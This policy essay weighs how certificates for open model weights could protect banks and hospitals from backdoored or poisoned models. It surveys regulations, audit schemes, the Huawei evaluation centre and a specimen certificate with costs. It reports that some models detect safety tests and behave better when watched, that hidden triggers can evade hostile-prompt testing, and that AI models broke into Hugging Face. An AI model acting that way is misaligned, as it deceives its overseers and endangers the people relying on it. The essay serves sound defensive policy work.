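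The Act addresses planted behavior more directly than any of the US rules for banks. It requires high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data and on "pre-trained components used in training". It calls the second kind of attack model poisoning. A base model that a bank downloads and fine-tunes is such a component.

But the Act doesn't name a test or set a detection rate. A bank could reasonably argue that it had complied by checking signatures, running a scanner and limiting what the system can do. Its declaration would mean that it had taken suitable measures, but the weights could still contain a backdoor.

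The Act also gives open-source developers lighter duties than the companies that build on their work. It exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk. Developers who openly release general-purpose models don't have to write the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. They lose this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

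Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, but nobody can find 250 poisoned documents by searching a summary. The bank is therefore responsible for guarding against poisoning, while the developer can withhold most of the information that would help the bank do so.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Its high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for credit scoring and a year later for medical devices, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A supplier that advertises a credit model as "AI Act certified" today is describing an assessment that the law doesn't yet require.

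The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies are writing one on cybersecurity for AI systems. Once the EU formally recognizes such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The finished standard could make the duty on model poisoning much more specific.

ETSI, another European standards body, has a baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223. Under the standard, developers should supply hashes of model components and justify using components that are poorly documented, and companies that use a released model should re-evaluate it themselves. These practices are sensible and would catch a swapped file, but the standard doesn't offer a way to show that a model has no backdoor.

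### Certificates about an organization

Suppliers are likely to offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organizations manage AI. The standard requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, and controls over data and suppliers. Private auditors read the organization's documents, interview its staff, and sample its records. The certificate confirms that the organization's management system meets the standard for a stated range of activities. It usually lasts three years, with yearly checks.

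The auditors don't have to test any model's weights, so a certified developer could still release a model with a backdoor. The certificate resembles the accreditation of a Trusted Foundry supplier, but without the security clearances or chain of custody.

Certifying a company can still help a bank choose a supplier. A certified company should be able to name the base model in its product, say who is responsible for it and explain how it handles reported defects. The bank could use this information if a researcher published a trigger for a backdoor in that model. An anonymous publisher on Hugging Face is unlikely to provide it.

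### Certificates about a model or an agent

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, is closer to certifying what a deployer would run. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents. Auditors review the applicant's controls, and testers attack the agent with hostile prompts. The certificate lasts a year, and the applicant has to repeat the technical tests at least every quarter.

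Repeated testing suits products that change often, and the insurance gives the insurer a financial reason to care about the quality of the tests. But hostile prompts mainly reveal failures that a tester can provoke, such as leaked data or unsafe use of tools. An invoice agent with a hidden trigger could pass every quarterly test if the testers never activate the trigger. A buyer should also check whether the certificate still applies if the supplier replaces the underlying model.

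HITRUST, whose security certificates are common in US healthcare, also offers one for AI systems. It covers the security controls around a system, so a hospital could use it to judge how well a supplier protects its model from tampering, but not what the model learned before the supplier obtained it.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has a scheme that issues certificates for models themselves. It invites companies to register their models for safety tests. CAICT planned to run the tests in June and July 2026, then issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Such a certificate can cover only how a model performed on the tests.

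| Scheme | Object examined | Examiner | Result | Search for planted behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI evaluation | One version of a model | US government | Published scores | None listed |
| White House framework | Advanced models, if the developer volunteers | US government | Nothing public | Unknown |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Complete system | Its provider | Provider's declaration | Measures "where appropriate" |
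| EU AI Act, medical devices | Complete device | Notified body | Certificate and provider's declaration | Measures "where appropriate" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organization | Private auditor | Certificate | None required |
| AIUC-1 | Agent and its maker's controls | Private auditor and testers | One-year certificate | Only what hostile prompts reveal |
| CAICT | Model | Chinese research institute | Certificate and results | Only what its tests reveal |

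### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of two House committees published the results of their investigation into Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee report, the models' behavior and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." The government tests described above may miss such differences.

Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The defense contractor Booz Allen ran a similar test, described in its report *What's in America's Code*. The test included 3,389 runs on five models, with eight coding tasks and 27 conditions that might trigger different behavior. Four of the models were Chinese and one was American, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.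 The testers also posed as developers for American, Chinese and Russian organizations.

This comes closer to a search for planted behavior than anything in CAISI's assessments, but the sample is small. Many runs ended in refusals, so Booz Allen could score only 1,016 runs for security flaws, an average of seven or eight for each combination of the five models and 27 conditions. The testers can also find planted behavior only under conditions they think to try.

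The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese models could detect safety tests and changed their behavior in response, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. If a model behaves more safely during a test than in use, a certificate based on that test will overstate its safety in use.

The report makes 12 recommendations. Under the heading "Know What Is Running", it calls for better records of which models companies use. The recommendations include a standard for recording a model's origin and a bill of materials for AI. These would help a bank trace a renamed model or respond to a known backdoor, but would not help it find a hidden one.

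The chairmen also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. They would ban the models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The US government counts finance and healthcare as critical infrastructure, so the ban could reach banks and hospitals, depending on which functions lawmakers consider high-risk. The ban would remove one group of possible attackers, but it wouldn't protect a bank from poisoned web pages in an American model's training data or from a dishonest adapter publisher in any country.

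None of this is law. In September, Congress advanced a separate bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports.

### How good is the comparison with Huawei?

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it. (Britain tried a different approach and set up a center to examine Huawei's products.)

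The comparison is strongest on tracing. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but a company can rename a model and build it into another product without telling anyone. The comparison is weaker on removal. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to a different model almost immediately. A hospital that had validated a medical device with one particular model would probably take much longer.

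Network equipment also differs from downloaded weights because it usually needs updates from its manufacturer, which could use them to add something harmful later. Downloaded weights can run for years without any contact with their developer, so anything harmful the developer planted has to be in the original file.

The report also cites breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breaches are a serious warning about how capable open models can help criminals. But a bank faces the same danger whether or not it has downloaded a Chinese model, so the breaches aren't a reason to expect hidden behavior in the bank's own copy.

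### The case for using these models

Companies that use Chinese models defend the choice partly by pointing to where the models run, though location doesn't change what is in the weights. According to IANS, the committees accept that running the models in the United States, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

Supporters of open models also argue that open weights give the customer more control. A bank can scan downloaded weights and keep them unchanged, but it can't do either with a model on a developer's servers. This is a good argument, since a closed American model could also contain planted behavior, and its customers would have fewer ways to look for it.

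Network defenders have also benefited. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, GLM-5.2 helped contain the attack.

The weakness of the alternatives is another difficulty for anyone proposing a ban. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, also concedes that none of the 16 notable open models it examined came with the full information about training data that the formal definition of open source requires.

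Critics reply that price is driving these decisions. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, says companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Some companies may change course without waiting for Congress. Cursor, for example, may drop its Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*.

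## What would a workable certificate for model weights contain, and who would pay for it?

No one can currently certify that model weights are free of planted behavior. A scheme could still certify narrower facts useful to banks and hospitals. The three older schemes give some idea of which facts to certify and what can go wrong.

| | Trusted Foundry | Common Criteria | FIPS 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
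| What it vouches for | The maker's staff, premises and procedures | The security claims made for a product | A cryptographic module's conformance to a standard |
| Who pays | Mainly the Department of Defense | The vendor | The vendor |
| Time taken | No typical figure; one program waited over two years to use an unaccredited plant | Months to two years, sometimes longer | Two to four months of testing, then a government review that has taken up to two years |
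| Treatment of changes | Accreditation covers the supplier's process, so each new chip needs no certificate | New versions need a new evaluation or a review of the changes | Patched versions need approval, with a cheaper procedure for security fixes |
| Main failure | Its main supplier left the business | Serious flaws survived repeated evaluations | It approved an algorithm that probably had a backdoor |

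Common Criteria's "target of evaluation", the specific product being evaluated, suits weights well because hashes can identify the exact files. A certificate for weights could also borrow FIPS 140's use of tests that a computer can repeat for every version, and its practice of stating caveats plainly, such as the one about the strength of the Go module's keys. Trusted Foundry's chain of custody would be useful too, since weights can pass through several parties before reaching a bank.

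Other features are not worth copying. Common Criteria has let vendors choose which functions a laboratory tests, and evaluators can accept a component's existing certificate without repeating the evaluation. None of the three schemes publishes how often its examiners miss a planted flaw, the figure a buyer worried about backdoors most needs.

### What Britain learned from examining Huawei

Trusted Foundry excludes suppliers that the US government distrusts, and FIPS 140 does not assess whether a supplier can be trusted. Britain let phone companies buy Huawei's network equipment while security-cleared staff examined it at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre and employed the staff.

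A parliamentary committee doubted that such a center could be independent and wanted government employees to run it, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The government left the staff on Huawei's payroll because outsiders would not have had full access to the company's products, code and engineers, according to Softpedia's *The spy agency will not be in charge of employing staff* (2013). In 2014 the government added an oversight board, chaired by an official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

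In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the center's work had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security. For 2017–18, it could give "only limited assurance" of this, and it never restored the higher level of assurance in its later published reports.

One reason was that nobody could be confident that the source code the evaluators had was the code Huawei had used to build the software running in British networks, a problem the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019. By the end of that year, the center had matched source code to finished software for eight builds, each as a special project. Four British operators were also running five versions of the same 5G base station, so evaluating one version showed little about the others.

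The other reason was poor engineering. The center found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and more in 2019. When Huawei fixed one critical set, it introduced another major problem. According to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. They limited their assurance because they could not trust Huawei to build or maintain its products well.

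A laboratory examining weights would not have to match source code to software, because a hash shows in seconds whether a bank is running the examined files. But it would have no source code to read and would be much less certain of what the files could do, so "limited assurance" is probably the best verdict it could honestly give on planted behavior.

The Huawei case also shows why an audit of a company's procedures can't replace an examination of its products. In March 2020, an audit for the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, found Huawei's development process compliant on every listed requirement, including control of the build environment and protection of software integrity (GSMA, *Huawei RAN NESAS Audit Report*, 2020). The oversight board's report that year described continuing problems with how Huawei built its software. The two reports may have covered different versions, but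 a buyer who had seen only the GSMA's results would have had a much more favorable view of Huawei's development process.

### Existing proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers, also concentrates on companies. It proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check leading developers' safety and security claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and gives rough costs, which it calls very uncertain.

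| Level | Duration | Access | Ability to detect deception | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the system, some internal information | None | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Misses sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant records | Catches most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
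| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Catches deliberate deception, except by entirely new methods | Several million dollars a year |

A bank worried about a dishonest developer would need AAL-3 or AAL-4, because auditors at the lower levels assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if large investments began soon.

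These audits also depend on the developer's cooperation, and a good report on a base model's developer wouldn't cover an adapter made by someone else. Brundage and colleagues focus on companies partly because examining one component can lead auditors to the wrong conclusion about the whole system. A certificate for weights carries the same risk because it covers only one component of an agent.

Two of their ideas would suit such a certificate. The certificate should list the assumptions behind each finding, and a finding should lapse automatically when any of its assumptions fails. An official body should supervise the auditors and be able to revoke their accreditation, much as a US oversight board supervises the accountants who audit public companies.

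Other proposals are narrower. ServeGuard, from Dahlem and Vieira, certifies one structural property of an adapter. Jha and colleagues want researchers to measure how much an attacker can change a model by controlling a given number of training examples, so that developers could demonstrate resistance to poisoning before release. They also call for methods for removing backdoors that produce verifiable evidence of the removal, which current methods can't provide.

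### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for an invented model that a bank might use to process invoices. All its results are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Larch 8B, release 1.2, 4-bit copy, no adapter |
| Files | Hash of each weights file, the tokenizer, the configuration and the message template |
| Precision | 4-bit; the laboratory reproduced the files exactly from the developer's signed originals |
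| Serving setup | Named software version, chip type and settings |
| Use tested | Reads invoices in English and requests payments through one tool |
| Adversary assumed | Anyone who alters the files after signing; anyone who planted a fixed trigger phrase through training examples |
| Ordinary tests | 3,000 invoices and no improper payment requests; failure rate on similar invoices below 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
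| Backdoor scan | No alarm |
| Scanner's record in blind trials | Caught 45 of 50 planted backdoors, but only 12 of 50 when the attacker knew the scanner; flagged 2 of 300 clean models |
| Provenance | Valid developer signature; the developer supplied dataset hashes, but nobody independent examined the data |
| Exclusions | Other languages, tools, adapters, precisions and hardware; triggers based on topic, tone or context; the bank's payment software |
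| Conclusion | Limited assurance: the laboratory found no planted behavior of the kinds tested, but the model may contain some |
| Payment and earlier attempts | Forty banks paid; no laboratory had evaluated this model before |
| Expiry | Six months after issue |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A published trigger, a stolen signing key, a false statement by the developer, or a catch rate below 80% in new trials |

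The bank's software can check the hashes each time it loads the model. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) reports that the same weights can behave differently on different hardware, so the laboratory must test the model on the hardware the bank uses. A bank that rents access to the model from a hosting company can't check the files itself. In principle, each output could carry a cryptographic certificate naming the weights and the secure hardware that produced it, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), this exists only in academic work and no vendor offers it.

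The certificate's entry for the assumed adversary largely determines how far a result of "no alarm" can be trusted. In the specimen, the scanner catches 90% of backdoors made by attackers who don't know about it and 24% of those made by attackers who do. A certificate that listed only the 90% figure would badly mislead a bank that expected a capable attacker. That figure is also uncertain because it comes from 45 catches in 50 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

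These figures would come from blind trials like those NIST ran for TrojAI. The scheme owner would need to build new models for the trials regularly, since a laboratory could otherwise tune its scanner to the old ones.

The withdrawal field also needs a deadline and a responsible official. US Common Criteria policy already required vendors to report flaws in certified products, as the DoD Office of Inspector General notes, but the Ivanti products still weren't removed promptly. For weights, the scheme could suspend a certificate within a day of receiving a credible trigger and investigate afterward. A false report would cause some disruption, but a bank can switch off a payments agent for a few days more easily than it can recover stolen money.

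### Separate levels for tampering and dishonest developers

A certificate could give one level for protection against tampering after release (T) and another for protection against a dishonest or compromised developer (D). A single grade would be misleading, because a model with excellent signatures could earn it despite a weak search for backdoors. Each level below includes the ones before it.

| Level | Tampering after release (T) | Dishonest or compromised developer (D) |
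|---|---|---|
| 0 | No check | No check |
| 1 | Files match the developer's signed release | Laboratory ran published detectors |
| 2 | Somebody independent reproduced any conversion | Laboratory added unpublished detectors and a longer audit, with error rates from blind trials |
| 3 | Deployer's software checks the files and the certificate's status at every start | Independent observers or secure hardware recorded the training, and examiners inspected the data |

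The specimen would be rated T2/D1, and the bank could raise it to T3 by setting up its own software correctly. Any developer could make T3 possible at little cost by signing its files and publishing its conversion settings. D1 is feasible for models of the sizes researchers have tested detectors on. D2 would make it harder for an attacker to rehearse against the laboratory's tools, but outsiders couldn't repeat the secret tests, so they would have to rely on the blind trials.

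Nobody can offer D3 for a large language model today. Even D3 would leave some risk, because examiners might miss a few hundred poisoned documents. No D level should therefore have a name like "backdoor-free".

### Rules for fine-tuned, merged and quantized copies

Open models tend to go through many rounds of modification by different people, often in different countries. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that this makes it easier for one person to introduce a backdoor. A certification scheme would need a rule for each common kind of change, including merges, in which someone combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them.

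| Change | Effect on T level | Effect on D level |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy under a new name | None | None |
| Quantized copy | Kept if somebody independent reproduces the conversion | Laboratory repeats the tests at the new precision |
| Adapter | Publisher signs it and names the base model | Laboratory evaluates the adapter and base together |
| Fine-tune | Publisher signs it and names the parent | New evaluation, which can include a comparison with the parent |
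| Merge | Publisher signs it and names every parent | New evaluation, whatever levels the parents had |
| New serving software or chip | None | Laboratory repeats a short set of tests |

*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes a way to enforce the naming of parent models. Each derived model would carry a cryptographic link to the verified state of its predecessor, and deployers would refuse to run unsigned models. Anyone who discovered a backdoor in a base model could follow the links to find every certified descendant.

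Such links preserve evidence of a model's ancestry, which supports the T level, but they don't preserve the D level, because anyone who fine-tunes a clean model can add a backdoor and still truthfully name the clean model as the parent. The proposal therefore goes too far in suggesting that with these links "security guarantees remain intact as models evolve".

A hospital that retrains every week could put its changes in an adapter, as it might under FIPS 140. An automatic comparison would check each weekly adapter for unusual changes, and a laboratory would evaluate the current one every three months. Between evaluations, the certificate should list the adapter as provisional, and a pharmacist should keep reviewing its output.

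### Can a certificate arrive before the next model?

An evaluation of model weights has to finish within weeks to be useful for new models. If a developer replaces its main model every six months, an evaluation that takes a year, like a typical Level 1 FIPS 140 validation in late 2025, would end just as the second replacement came out. A Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4, which can take one to two years, would end two to four models behind.

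If an evaluation required 28 person-weeks, four people could finish it in seven weeks. With two more weeks for review, banks would have the certificate about four months before the next model appeared. Developers could shorten the wait by giving laboratories the files before release. The American and British governments published their tests of Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights, so early testing is practical, at least for capabilities.

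Many deployers don't need the newest model. If an agent reads invoices well, a bank might use the same weights for two years and renew the certificate three times. Brundage and colleagues warn that when companies change their AI systems, findings about those systems can become misleading within days or weeks. A downloaded file doesn't change, so its certificate should stay useful for longer.

### An illustrative budget

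The following budget assumes that each specialist costs $300,000 a year and works 50 weeks, or $6,000 a week. All the quantities are assumptions.

| Item | Work each year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| New base models | 20, each needing 28 person-weeks and $50,000 of computing | $4.36 million |
| Fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies | 200, each needing 3 person-weeks and $7,000 of computing | $5.00 million |
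| Renewals for base models | 60, each needing 2 person-weeks and $4,000 of computing | $0.96 million |
| Blind trials | New planted and clean models for testing the laboratories | $2.00 million |
| Register, review and incident response | 8 staff | $2.40 million |
| Total | | $14.72 million |

If 1,000 banks and hospitals shared the total equally, each would pay $14,720 a year. That is less than NIST's $16,000 fee for reviewing one Level 1 cryptographic module. If only 100 shared it, each would pay $147,200 a year.

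The number of person-weeks per base model is the least certain assumption. At $218,000, each evaluation would cost less than an AAL-1 audit, partly because it wouldn't examine the developer as a company. If each cost $1 million, like an AAL-2 audit, the total would rise to $30.36 million, or $30,360 for each of 1,000 members. More hours wouldn't necessarily produce better answers. The auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise spent 240 hours on five models and did worse than chance.

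Hiring qualified people could be harder than raising the money. The scheme would need about 34 specialists, plus the people who run the blind trials. The Huawei center had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations that year. Its oversight board expected hiring to be difficult because security specialists were in short supply.

The budget would also cover only 200 derivatives, less than 0.2% of the more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. Most small publishers' models would remain uncertified, and a bank that wanted one would have to pay for an evaluation or choose another model. If a hospital insisted on a full evaluation of each weekly fine-tune, laboratory costs would be $1.3 million a year, compared with $100,000 for quarterly evaluations.

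### Who would pay?

Vendors pay for Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certification because it helps them sell to governments. Huawei paid for its center to protect its British sales. The company agreed to the center's annual budget, but the British government chose which products to examine and paid for a yearly audit of the center's independence.

That arrangement mostly worked, but the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) says a contractual matter had limited the government's choice of products in practice, and Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late. A developer that gives weights away has much less to gain than Huawei did. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

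Banks and hospitals have a better reason to want accurate results, because they bear the losses. But if they fund the testing jointly, a bank that pays nothing can still download the same model and read the same certificate. A group of deployers could offer its members benefits such as a say in which models and serving setups the laboratory tests. Supervisors could also accept the shared evaluation as part of each member's validation work. The group shouldn't restrict warnings about backdoors to its members, however, since that would leave patients at other hospitals in danger.

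Sites such as Hugging Face are well placed to check signatures and record each model's parent models at upload, but they could not evaluate nearly 3 million models in depth. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them. A site that depends on publishers also has a commercial reason not to warn users about popular models.

Government funding would remove the problem of nonpaying users. The $10 million that Congress gave NIST to evaluate Chinese models would cover about two-thirds of the illustrative budget. But governments can stop publishing results. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no annual report on the Huawei center had become public since 2021. The UK government has since replaced the oversight board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK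 government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. A law setting up a certification scheme for weights should therefore require that results be published.

An insurer that covered losses from planted behavior would have a financial interest in good tests. The AI Underwriting Company, which is behind the AIUC-1 standard for agents, also helps fund AVERI, an audit institute led by Brundage. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million and wants $13 million to cover 14 staff. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are no public cases of deliberate backdoors in widely used open models, so insurers are more likely to join a certification scheme that already produces data than to start one.

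It would probably be most practical for governments to pay for the blind trials, the register and incident response, which benefit everyone, and for deployers to pay for evaluations of the models they want to use. Under the illustrative budget, governments would pay $4.4 million a year and 1,000 deployers would pay $10,320 each. Developers would mainly contribute signed files, training records and early access.

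### Objections

The most serious objection is that certificates would give false comfort. The Huawei center's work did so even though its verdict was discouraging. In April 2019, Huawei (2019) announced that the oversight board's latest report "confirms" there were no backdoors in the company's technology. The board had reached no such conclusion, and its evaluators couldn't even be sure that the code they had examined was the code in use.

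A scheme could require anyone advertising a certificate to include its conclusion and exclusions, and it could avoid awarding a simple badge. Some buyers would still read "certified" as "safe". Supervisors could limit the damage by refusing to accept a certificate as a substitute for payment limits or a pharmacist's check. Deployers would then save less than they had hoped, but they would be much less exposed when a certificate turned out to be wrong.

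Certification can also favor large firms. A company with thousands of customers can afford $218,000, but someone who shares an adapter for free is unlikely to spend $25,000 to certify it. Having deployers pay helps only partly, because they will mostly choose models that are already popular. If regulators made certificates compulsory, banks and hospitals might depend on the same few models. Keeping the scheme voluntary and offering T1 at almost no cost would reduce this risk.

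Renewing certificates would partly address another possible objection, that they would soon be obsolete. A laboratory can run new detectors on the same files for a fraction of the original cost.

Withdrawal is a harder problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that people were downloading OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and that nobody can reliably stop the use of existing copies. If a laboratory found a backdoor in such a model, the scheme could suspend the certificate within a day. That would protect banks and hospitals whose software checks the register, but other users would have to learn of the suspension some other way.
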